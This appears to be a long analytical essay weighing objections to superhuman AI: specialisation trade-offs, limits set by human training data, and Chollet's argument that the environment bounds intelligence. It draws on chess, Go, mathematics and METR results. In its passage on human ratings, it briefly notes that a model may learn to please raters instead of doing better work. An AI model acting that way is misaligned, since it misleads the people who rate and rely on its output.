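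Negative transfer is a real problem, but Goldfeder and colleagues offer little evidence of how large it is in current systems. They cite a 2017 overview of the subject, which predates large language models, and they accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure. They also mention a remedy used in some models, which send each input to a small part of the network that specialises in inputs of that kind. They count this as support for specialisation, and predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will lose to a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". With this exception they concede most of the argument, because a single machine with specialised parts can still do both jobs.

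Their next argument is about planning. In one classic planning problem, a list of true-or-false facts describes the world, each action changes some of the facts, and the planner must find a series of actions that reaches the goal. Fifty facts again allow about 1.1 quadrillion possible situations, and in the worst case every known method has to search an enormous number of them. LeCun makes the same point with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion.

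People face these numbers too and still plan journeys. Worst-case results describe the hardest examples of a problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that planning is often possible in practice because real situations have structure that a planner can use. They conclude that an agent should restrict itself to certain kinds of situations. But a machine could restrict itself to the situations that people deal with and still plan far better than people do.

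The best evidence that Goldfeder and colleagues offer is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its designers tailored both the network and the training to this one problem, and AlphaFold was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They expect future designers to need less knowledge of proteins, but think a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

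### Hoel's argument from biology

Biologists have long studied such trade-offs. Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who found that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel based an argument against superintelligence on this idea in a 2017 essay, which he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective.

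Hoel imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness), reproduce faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that no such creature could exist, because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in another. He thinks the same is true of minds. No single brain or network could play perfect Go, pick out two matching pixels on a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and also plan world domination. He bases this on a broad principle that improving a system in one way handicaps it in another, rather than on the no-free-lunch theorems, whose assumptions he recognises as limited.

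A reader of the essay replied that trade-offs don't prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a point beyond which a mind can get better at some things only by getting worse at others, but a mind well short of that point can improve in many ways at once, and humans could be far short of it. The reader added that the speed of light limits every vehicle, but vehicles can still be very fast by human standards.

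The blogger Kaura points out in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that human civilisation already comes fairly close to being a superorganism. People can live almost anywhere on Earth that interests them. Tardigrades may survive disasters that would kill us, but people can remove all the tardigrades from a square kilometre if they want to, and tardigrades can't do the same to people.

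Kaura's main reply is that many of the trade-offs in the brain come from biology and not from intelligence as such:

- Thinking takes a lot of energy, which an animal has to find as food, and produces heat that the body has to get rid of.
- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the canal can't get much wider in a species that walks upright.
- Smaller neurons can sit closer together, which seems to help with complex information, but human neurons are already near the size at which random electrical misfires become a serious problem.
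- Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a bigger brain would also have longer delays.

None of these limits applies to a data centre, which can fill a building, draw power from the grid and send signals far faster than nerves do. Computers have their own limits on energy, heat and communication, and Kaura grants that brains still beat supercomputers at some basic tasks because brains do so much in parallel. The limits of brains are therefore poor evidence about the limits of machines, though the comparison doesn't show how far machines can go.

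Hoel also pictures mental abilities as sliders, most of which go down when another goes up. He mentions savants, who are brilliant at one thing and impaired at others. Kaura answers that savants are rare and that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, as psychologists have found since Spearman. Where two styles of thinking do conflict, a machine might be able to switch one off while using the other, which people can do only to a small extent.

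Hoel has since partly changed his mind. In a note to the updated essay, he stands by his principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he admits that single systems can now do well at many tasks without the switching between modules he had described, and he expects to see "general" AI equivalent to humans in his lifetime.

### Specialists against general models

Specialized systems still beat general ones at chess, but recent results don't clearly favor them overall. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google platform for AI competitions, held an exhibition chess tournament for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, but it played far below master strength, and even further below the specialized engine Stockfish. Proteins are similar. LeCun said in the 2026 interview that the models that work well for proteins "are really specialized", though he hopes more generic ones will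 follow.

In mathematics, a general model overtook specialists within a year. Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days of computing. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit.

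Google had given this version of Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some hints about how to approach Olympiad questions, so its result only partly supports the case for generality. The method is closer to LeCun's own recipe of broad training followed by a smaller amount of specialisation. Chess may suit specialists particularly well because the rules never change and a program can play itself millions of times. Most human work has no fixed rules and draws on language and general knowledge that a specialist would have to acquire anyway.

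### General systems that use specialists

A general system doesn't have to match a specialist if it can use one. A language model that can run programs could install the free chess engine Stockfish and copy its moves. The model would then play better than Magnus Carlsen without using any of its own capacity for chess. It could also use AlphaFold to predict protein structures, or write a new program for a task that no existing one handles.

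*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, has a toy model that shows what could go wrong. Suppose an AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and its power is the product of its scores on them. Suppose also that these three designs are equally hard to build:

| Design | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
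| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the best one to build, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. Joining it perfectly to a second specialist with scores of 5, 100 and 5 would give scores of 100, 100 and 5 and a power of 50,000. But in the post's example, different kinds of intelligence are hard to connect, and the pair manages only 21, 21 and 5. Its power is 2,205, less than that of the first specialist alone.

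So the value of combining specialists depends mainly on how well they connect. This was a reasonable worry in 2014, but today's language models can already operate many specialised programs through text and code. That makes the pessimistic numbers look less plausible for tools like Stockfish, whose output is a simple move. Combining specialists is harder when somebody has to weigh their results against each other, as in planning an expedition, an example from the discussion below the post.

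People can also use specialized systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, so access to them doesn't by itself put an AI ahead. The advantage goes to whoever is better at choosing these systems, building them and interpreting their output. Hoel expects specialized systems to outcompete any generalist, but Kaura argues that they will stop being effective competitors once a general AI can use their output better than people can. By then, the general AI would probably also be better than people at designing new specialized systems to defeat its rivals.

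Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed using many specialized AI systems instead of one general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of these tasks is developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research, and the whole collection could reach superhuman ability at every task people care about without any single agent that has goals of its own.

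Drexler therefore accepts that AI can exceed humans, even in every area, but disputes that this requires the kind of autonomous agent in the second premise of Ngo's argument. Kaura argues that people have large problems they can't solve even with specialised tools, because the results are too complex for them to put together, so somebody will build an agent that can. The general models that companies now sell to carry out long software projects fit this prediction better than Drexler's picture of separate services, although they also call on many separate tools.

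### What Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence concedes

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. They define it as intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They say that testing skills one by one would never end because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

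The measure lacks a definition of useful tasks and a way to compare a system that learns surgery quickly and chess slowly with one that does the reverse. Comparing their learning speeds requires deciding how much weight to give each task, which is the same problem that arises when comparing scores.

They also doubt that today's language models will get there, because these models produce text one piece at a time and their errors build up. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 pieces and about 0.004% for 1,000. But the formula treats every error as independent and permanent. A model that tests its own program can find and fix its mistakes, which is how such models finish long software tasks. Even if the criticism were right, it would count only against one design, not against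 superhuman AI in general. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend other designs, such as systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan.

In defining their goal, Goldfeder and colleagues concede nearly everything that a critic of superintelligence might want to deny. They reject Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", because it leaves out physical tasks and so isn't truly general. Their own goal includes physical tasks and requires the system to do them better than humans. They deny that such a system would be general, but not that it would be superhuman. Their goal is also close to what Ngo means in his first premise, which is about adaptable systems too.

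One remaining difference is that SAI has to be able to learn to beat humans at any task, but doesn't have to be good at all of them at once, and learning one might make it worse at another. This would seriously restrict a person, who can't train as a surgeon and a chess grandmaster in the same hours. But a developer could make thousands of copies of an AI and have each learn a different job. Together, the copies would then exceed humans at all of those jobs, and how long this took would depend on the learning speed that Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure.

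## The objection that human data sets a ceiling

Language models are first trained on text that people wrote, and critics have raised two objections based on this. One is that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them. The other is that useful human data will run out, and that progress will then slow or stop.

The best-known researchers who make these claims make fairly weak versions of them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that imitation can make a machine competent at many tasks but probably can't make it superhuman by itself. They also think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. But they expect machines to surpass people by learning from their own experience. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could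 run out* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compared the race for text to a "literal gold rush" and said the field might struggle to keep up its pace once the text runs out. Slower progress wouldn't imply that people will stay ahead.

### What next-token prediction aims at

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probability *p* to the token that the author wrote, the penalty is log₂(1/*p*) bits, the same as for predictors of coin tosses. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty.

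Suppose that 70% of writers would continue a sentence with "rain" and 30% with "snow". A model that assigns the words those same probabilities has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. If it gives them 50% each, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it gives "rain" 99% and "snow" 1%, the penalty is about 2 bits. The best possible model therefore reproduces the true frequencies of the next word, given the preceding text.

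A predictor at this optimum would adapt to each writer instead of imitating an average person. The earlier text usually contains clues about who is writing, so the best prediction after thirty moves of a grandmaster's game is a grandmaster's move, and after a string of blunders it is probably another blunder. A perfect predictor could continue a legal brief, a proof or a sonnet as the author of each would, which takes more breadth than any one author has.

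Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicted the primes from the product would have to factor it, which is far harder when the numbers are large. The example shows that perfect prediction, which is the target of training, would take more than human ability. No real model comes near that target, and the example doesn't show that training reaches it.

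The objection is partly right, though. To match the frequencies in human text, a model has to make human mistakes as often as people do, even if it contains the knowledge to avoid them.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the core of this objection in *Transcendence*. In their setting, a group of experts all answer the same questions, and each expert is equally likely to have produced any given answer. The best imitator then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so pure imitation in this setting never beats the best expert.

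Developers can get around the theorem by changing how the model chooses among its predictions. They can set a "temperature" τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three players find the best move in a position 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and otherwise choose one of two blunders. The imitator's probabilities might then be as follows.

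| Temperature | Best move | Blunder 1 | Blunder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is worse than the best of the three players. At 0.1 it is much better than any of them, although it has learned nothing new. A low temperature works like a majority vote, and the players make different mistakes, so their mistakes are outvoted.

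Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small language models on the games of players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given only the text of the moves and the result, not a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at weak settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

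The models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Under the usual rating formula, a 1500 player should score more than nine points in ten games against a 1000 player. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders, which other weak players wouldn't have made in the same position.

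The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of this dataset than in the other two. They suggest that a 1000 player is something like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. The 1500 players all lack some of the same understanding, and a vote among them can't supply it. A vote can even make play worse. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, an imitator at a temperature of 1 avoids it 40% of the time, and one at a very low temperature almost never does.

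*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its teachers. The first is majority voting, which the paper calls "skill denoising". In "skill selection", the model relies on different experts for different questions, and in "skill generalization", it goes beyond what the experts demonstrated. Selection alone would let a model outdo every individual in breadth, since no one is an expert in every field, but it wouldn't take the model past the best specialist in each field. Zhang and colleagues say their results offer no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

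### Replacing the example with a reward

The theorem's main assumption, that the model is trained to match human behaviour, doesn't hold for reinforcement learning. The model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. People may still write the scoring rules, but they don't have to show the model how to succeed.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, learned Go without seeing a single human game. Its training went roughly like this:

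1. Start with a neural network that has random settings. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, use the network to explore possible continuations, and choose a move that does well in this search. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen by itself.
3. Play a whole game against a copy of the same program, and let the rules of Go decide the winner.
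4. Train the network to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the winner.
5. Repeat with the improved network, whose searches are now better too.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on the games of strong human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. A program can therefore be better at imitating strong players and still play worse. In chess, AlphaZero also learned through self-play and surpassed Stockfish at full strength, while the models trained to imitate human players in the Transcendence experiment did not get past the level of a club player.

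Language models can learn in a similar way when a computer can check their work. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a program, and software compares the answers with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

This method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In Go, one side wins every game, so even random play provides a signal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries. If it succeeds only once in a million tries on average, that chance falls to 0.1%.

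Some evidence from 2025 suggested that this was a serious limit. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when they had hundreds. Training seemed to have made the models better at producing solutions they could already reach, which came from human text. A defender of the ceiling could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models better at using what they learned by imitation but adds little to it.

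### The mathematics of 2026

Problems that no person had solved are the best test of that conclusion. Benchmarks are less useful because someone has to know the answers already. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved in the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. It had then caught up with the experts who wrote the problems, but hadn't necessarily surpassed them.

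The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859, and many mathematicians thought it the most important unsolved problem in their field. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

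Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier area of mathematics and then steered the search towards one where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but we can't tell from it how far the model would have got without him.

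People had a smaller role in solving the invariant subspace problem, which is, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample, so the answer is no. An internal Claude model found it, and the company's researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three checkers.

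No model could have learned the solutions to these problems by imitation, because no solutions existed. Majority voting doesn't explain the solutions either, because none of the mathematicians who had tried the problems had found a correct proof. It is unclear how much the models owed to human mathematics and how much to training on checkable rewards, but either way they solved problems that humans had not. This refutes the claim that human data caps what a model can do in every field, though the claim could still be true of fields that have nothing like Lean to check answers.

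Explaining proofs is such a field within mathematics. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, but a proof checker doesn't measure how well a proof explains the result. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that nobody has a readable version of the Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

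### How much human text is left

The second objection is that developers will run out of human text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) combined trends in dataset size with projections of computing power, and predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate was adjusted for quality and because models can usefully be trained on the same text several times. If trends continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

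If the use of data keeps growing quickly, uncertainty about the size of the stock makes little difference to when it would run out. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Semafor in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used in training was tripling. At those rates, a stock ten times as large would last only a little over two years longer. But growth in demand can slow, which is one reason the forecast covers a longer period.

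Models would still have things to learn from if new text ran out. Silicon Canals describes the limit as "diminishing novelty", since a model can train on the same books again but gets no new human observations from them. Developers can try to make models learn more from each token, buy private text, use other kinds of data, such as video, or have models write new examples.

A model can learn something new from synthetic data if a program first removes the mistakes. Suppose that a model solves 20% of a set of problems, and a program throws away every wrong solution. The remaining solutions are all correct, so the model can learn from examples that are better than its usual work. The new information comes from the program's checks. If the model instead trains on everything it writes, it is roughly true that synthetic data can't contain anything the model didn't already know.

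Training environments extend this idea from single answers to whole tasks. A developer might give a model faulty software, tools and hidden tests, and let it work until the tests pass. Each attempt produces new data, so the supply depends on computing power and on how many good environments people or models can build, rather than on how much people have written. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games were synthetic data of this kind.

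Epoch AI forecast that the text could run out as early as 2026, and models improved rapidly that year. This counts against the idea that progress must stop when the text runs out, unless the companies still have a large reserve. It doesn't refute the forecast itself, because only the companies know how much text they have used. Both objections now depend on what happens in areas where nobody can easily tell good work from bad.

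### Longer tasks with checkable answers

The most widely used measure of progress on checkable work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon", the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and then fits a curve. In a simple version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

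1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time that a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours succeeds half the time at 8-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of 2 hours or less. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

AI time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons had been doubling every four months and that the update, which adds much longer tasks, found some abilities still improving exponentially.

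The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date models reach a given horizon by nearly five months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AIs, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so progress through that range looked more impressive than it was. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks do get steadily harder.

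In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI does worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the extrapolations rely on a conversion from Epoch AI's index, and staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. But gaps this large are good evidence that a model can be much better at tidy tasks than at the messy ones that make up most work.

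### Work that is slow, costly or hard to score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments worse than people did. These results fit the objection, but they come from a single date, so they can't show that models will stay behind people at such work.

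The difficulty has several sources. Some results arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games per second, whereas a scientist who chooses a new line of research may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice. Some attempts, such as slow physical experiments, are impractical to repeat thousands of times. Some work has no agreed standard. An unreliable score can do more harm than a slow one. In the earlier example, a perfect checker left only correct solutions. With a checker that let through half of the wrong ones, only a third of the surviving solutions would be correct, and the model would learn mostly from wrong solutions.

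People can do the checking. Most of us can recognise a good joke or a clear explanation that we couldn't have written, so human ratings can train a model to produce better work than the raters could. Ratings can't reliably guide improvements that the raters wouldn't recognise, and a model that learns from ratings may learn to please the raters instead of doing better work.

A model might not need direct training on such tasks if the skills it learns from checkable ones carry over. They should if a single underlying ability drives benchmark scores, but they may not if developers have to train each ability separately. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had gained little in other areas. But when the researchers trained one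 model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other areas, while imitating worked solutions often reduced it. Reinforcement learning, which escapes the limits of imitation, may therefore also transfer better. However, most of the other tasks in the study had definite answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether the skills would carry over to choosing a research direction.

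In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically. Progress had not sped up in the same way on another test, in which models had no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because companies had not trained for that setup, but it had too little earlier data to be confident. If skills carried over fully, progress should have sped up there too.

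Scarce feedback limits people too. A scientist might complete a few dozen projects in a career, and has to learn what makes a good one from those and from colleagues' experience. A company whose model assists thousands of scientists could collect far more outcomes, though it would have to wait just as long for each. People currently have better judgment than AI, which shows that it is possible to learn a lot from very little feedback. Today's training methods may be worse at this than brains are, but that would be a weakness in the methods rather than a limit set by human data.

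AI's weaker judgment also slows its progress less if people make up for it. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Researchers there can choose the questions themselves and leave the checkable parts of the work to the models. People are still needed as long as their judgment is better, but working this way also speeds up the research that could remove their advantage.

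## François Chollet's objection that the environment limits intelligence

Slow experiments and scarce feedback are limits outside the machine. François Chollet focused on limits of this kind in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, where the no-free-lunch theorem was one of several arguments. He thinks that what a mind can do depends on its body, its surroundings and the culture it grows up in, so engineers can't keep making an AI more intelligent just by improving the AI itself.

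Chollet argued against the forecast that an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would soon make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Ngo's first premise has no deadline, so it could be true even if this forecast is wrong. Chollet's arguments count against the premise only if they show a limit on how intelligent AI can become, not just on how quickly it can improve.

Chollet later explained his view in a podcast excerpt, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* (AI Podcast Clips). He objects to treating intelligence as a property of the brain alone, "like the height of a building". In his view, intelligence emerges from the interaction between a brain, a body and an environment, and whenever one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His essay compares this to a factory, where speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase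 output.

### Octopus bodies and feral children

Chollet imagines putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes prepared for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He also cites children who grew up in the wild. He admits the evidence is scarce, but says they can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation.

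In his passage-by-passage reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the human brain that controls movement might never adapt to an octopus's body, because our ancestors didn't evolve to control one. But he expects that people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes, or train a neural network to operate it.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer about feral children. Evolution tends to rely on whatever is always present. Human vision doesn't develop well without light in childhood, because our ancestors' children always had light. They also always had other people around, so the brain could come to depend on human company. Engineers don't have to build the same dependence into a machine. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human players by learning only from games against itself. No person who had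 to reinvent Go alone could do that.

Go is a convenient example for Yudkowsky, because a computer can simulate everything that matters in the game. He sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, but that doesn't show that science would be as easy to learn. A better reply to the point about feral children is that developers train today's language models on far more of human culture than any child could read.

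Chollet's point about the environment is stronger when a model faces something new. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. Even so, Chollet's examples show only that a mind needs some experience of a new environment. As Yudkowsky points out, they don't show that it needs decades of experience rather than days.

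### What exceptional people achieve

Chollet argues that if what people can do depended mainly on their brains, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but in practice they don't. On the podcast he added that many people may be as gifted as Einstein without anyone knowing it. Einstein became famous because his genius met a big problem at the right time, and otherwise he might have remained a patent clerk.

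The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with this part of the essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He thinks the few individuals who have greatly influenced history typically had more than intelligence to help them. He mentions the "rather sad story" of William James Sidis, a celebrated child prodigy who lived in obscurity as an adult.

Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself argues that people differ too little for us to learn much about machines from the comparison. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten ((1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024), so natural selection would rarely have the chance to favour the combination. Any complicated mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and even Einstein's brain had much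 the same design as everyone else's. An AI could be far larger and faster than any brain. Someone who applied Chollet's method to chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that humans could never walk on the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees have not built rockets.

This reply undermines Chollet's inference but does not establish the opposite. The careers of clever people are poor evidence about whether a mind far outside the human range would gain enormous power from its intelligence or much less than Yudkowsky expects.

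The patent clerk example applies less well to machines. Whether a gifted person ever meets the right problem depends a lot on chance, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model and give each a different problem. If Chollet is right that much human talent goes to waste, AI could have an advantage that doesn't depend on better brains.

### The knowledge stored in civilisation

Chollet also holds that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words. He argues that if AI ever surpasses an individual human, it will be because billions of people have worked towards it over thousands of years. He concludes that neither a single AI nor a single person could design a better AI alone.

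Yudkowsky replies that this argument assumes that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has, and that Chollet gives no support for this assumption. Deep Blue is already a counterexample to the general version of it in chess. People also combine their efforts rather inefficiently. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents in a single game, even though they discussed their moves in an online forum and four chess masters guided them.

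Chollet could reasonably answer that designing an AI is different from playing chess, which needs no laboratories or factories. But his premise about stored knowledge doesn't give people an advantage over machines. An AI can learn from the same books and use the same software as people, so it doesn't have to recreate civilisation. Yudkowsky adds that developers can copy what one machine has learned to another, whereas each new person has to learn everything from scratch.

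### Whether science advances in a straight line

Chollet regards science as perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, since it produces tools and ideas that scientists use for further research. Yet he thinks its progress has been linear. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics is not advancing much faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, each researcher needs more training and works in a narrower field, which offsets the gains from better tools.

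Barak disagrees with him on this point. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He adds that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger than ours and ran faster.

But Barak expects progress to come from better tools rather than from simulated people, a view close to Chollet's. He sees no use in treating algorithms as a new species. He has reservations about the language of the second-species argument more than about the danger, as he also sees a "nontrivial chance" that people will create a technology that destroys them.

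Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a unified machine. He offers no evidence for that explanation in his reply. His objection to Chollet's more general claim, that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor, is stronger because the world economy has done so for a long time.

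Scientific progress has no standard unit, so the dispute depends partly on what one counts. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the transistor count grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. Linear progress also has no ceiling, and two researchers can both advance at a steady rate while the faster one keeps getting further ahead.

### How much a bottleneck slows research

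Chollet writes that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". To test this, Yudkowsky imagines researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, but he finds it very hard to believe it wouldn't speed up at all.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for an experiment. An AI thinks faster, but its experiments take just as long.

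| Speed of thinking | Days of thinking | Days of experiment | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times faster | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Instant | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

In general, if a share *p* of the time goes on work that can become *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

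1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

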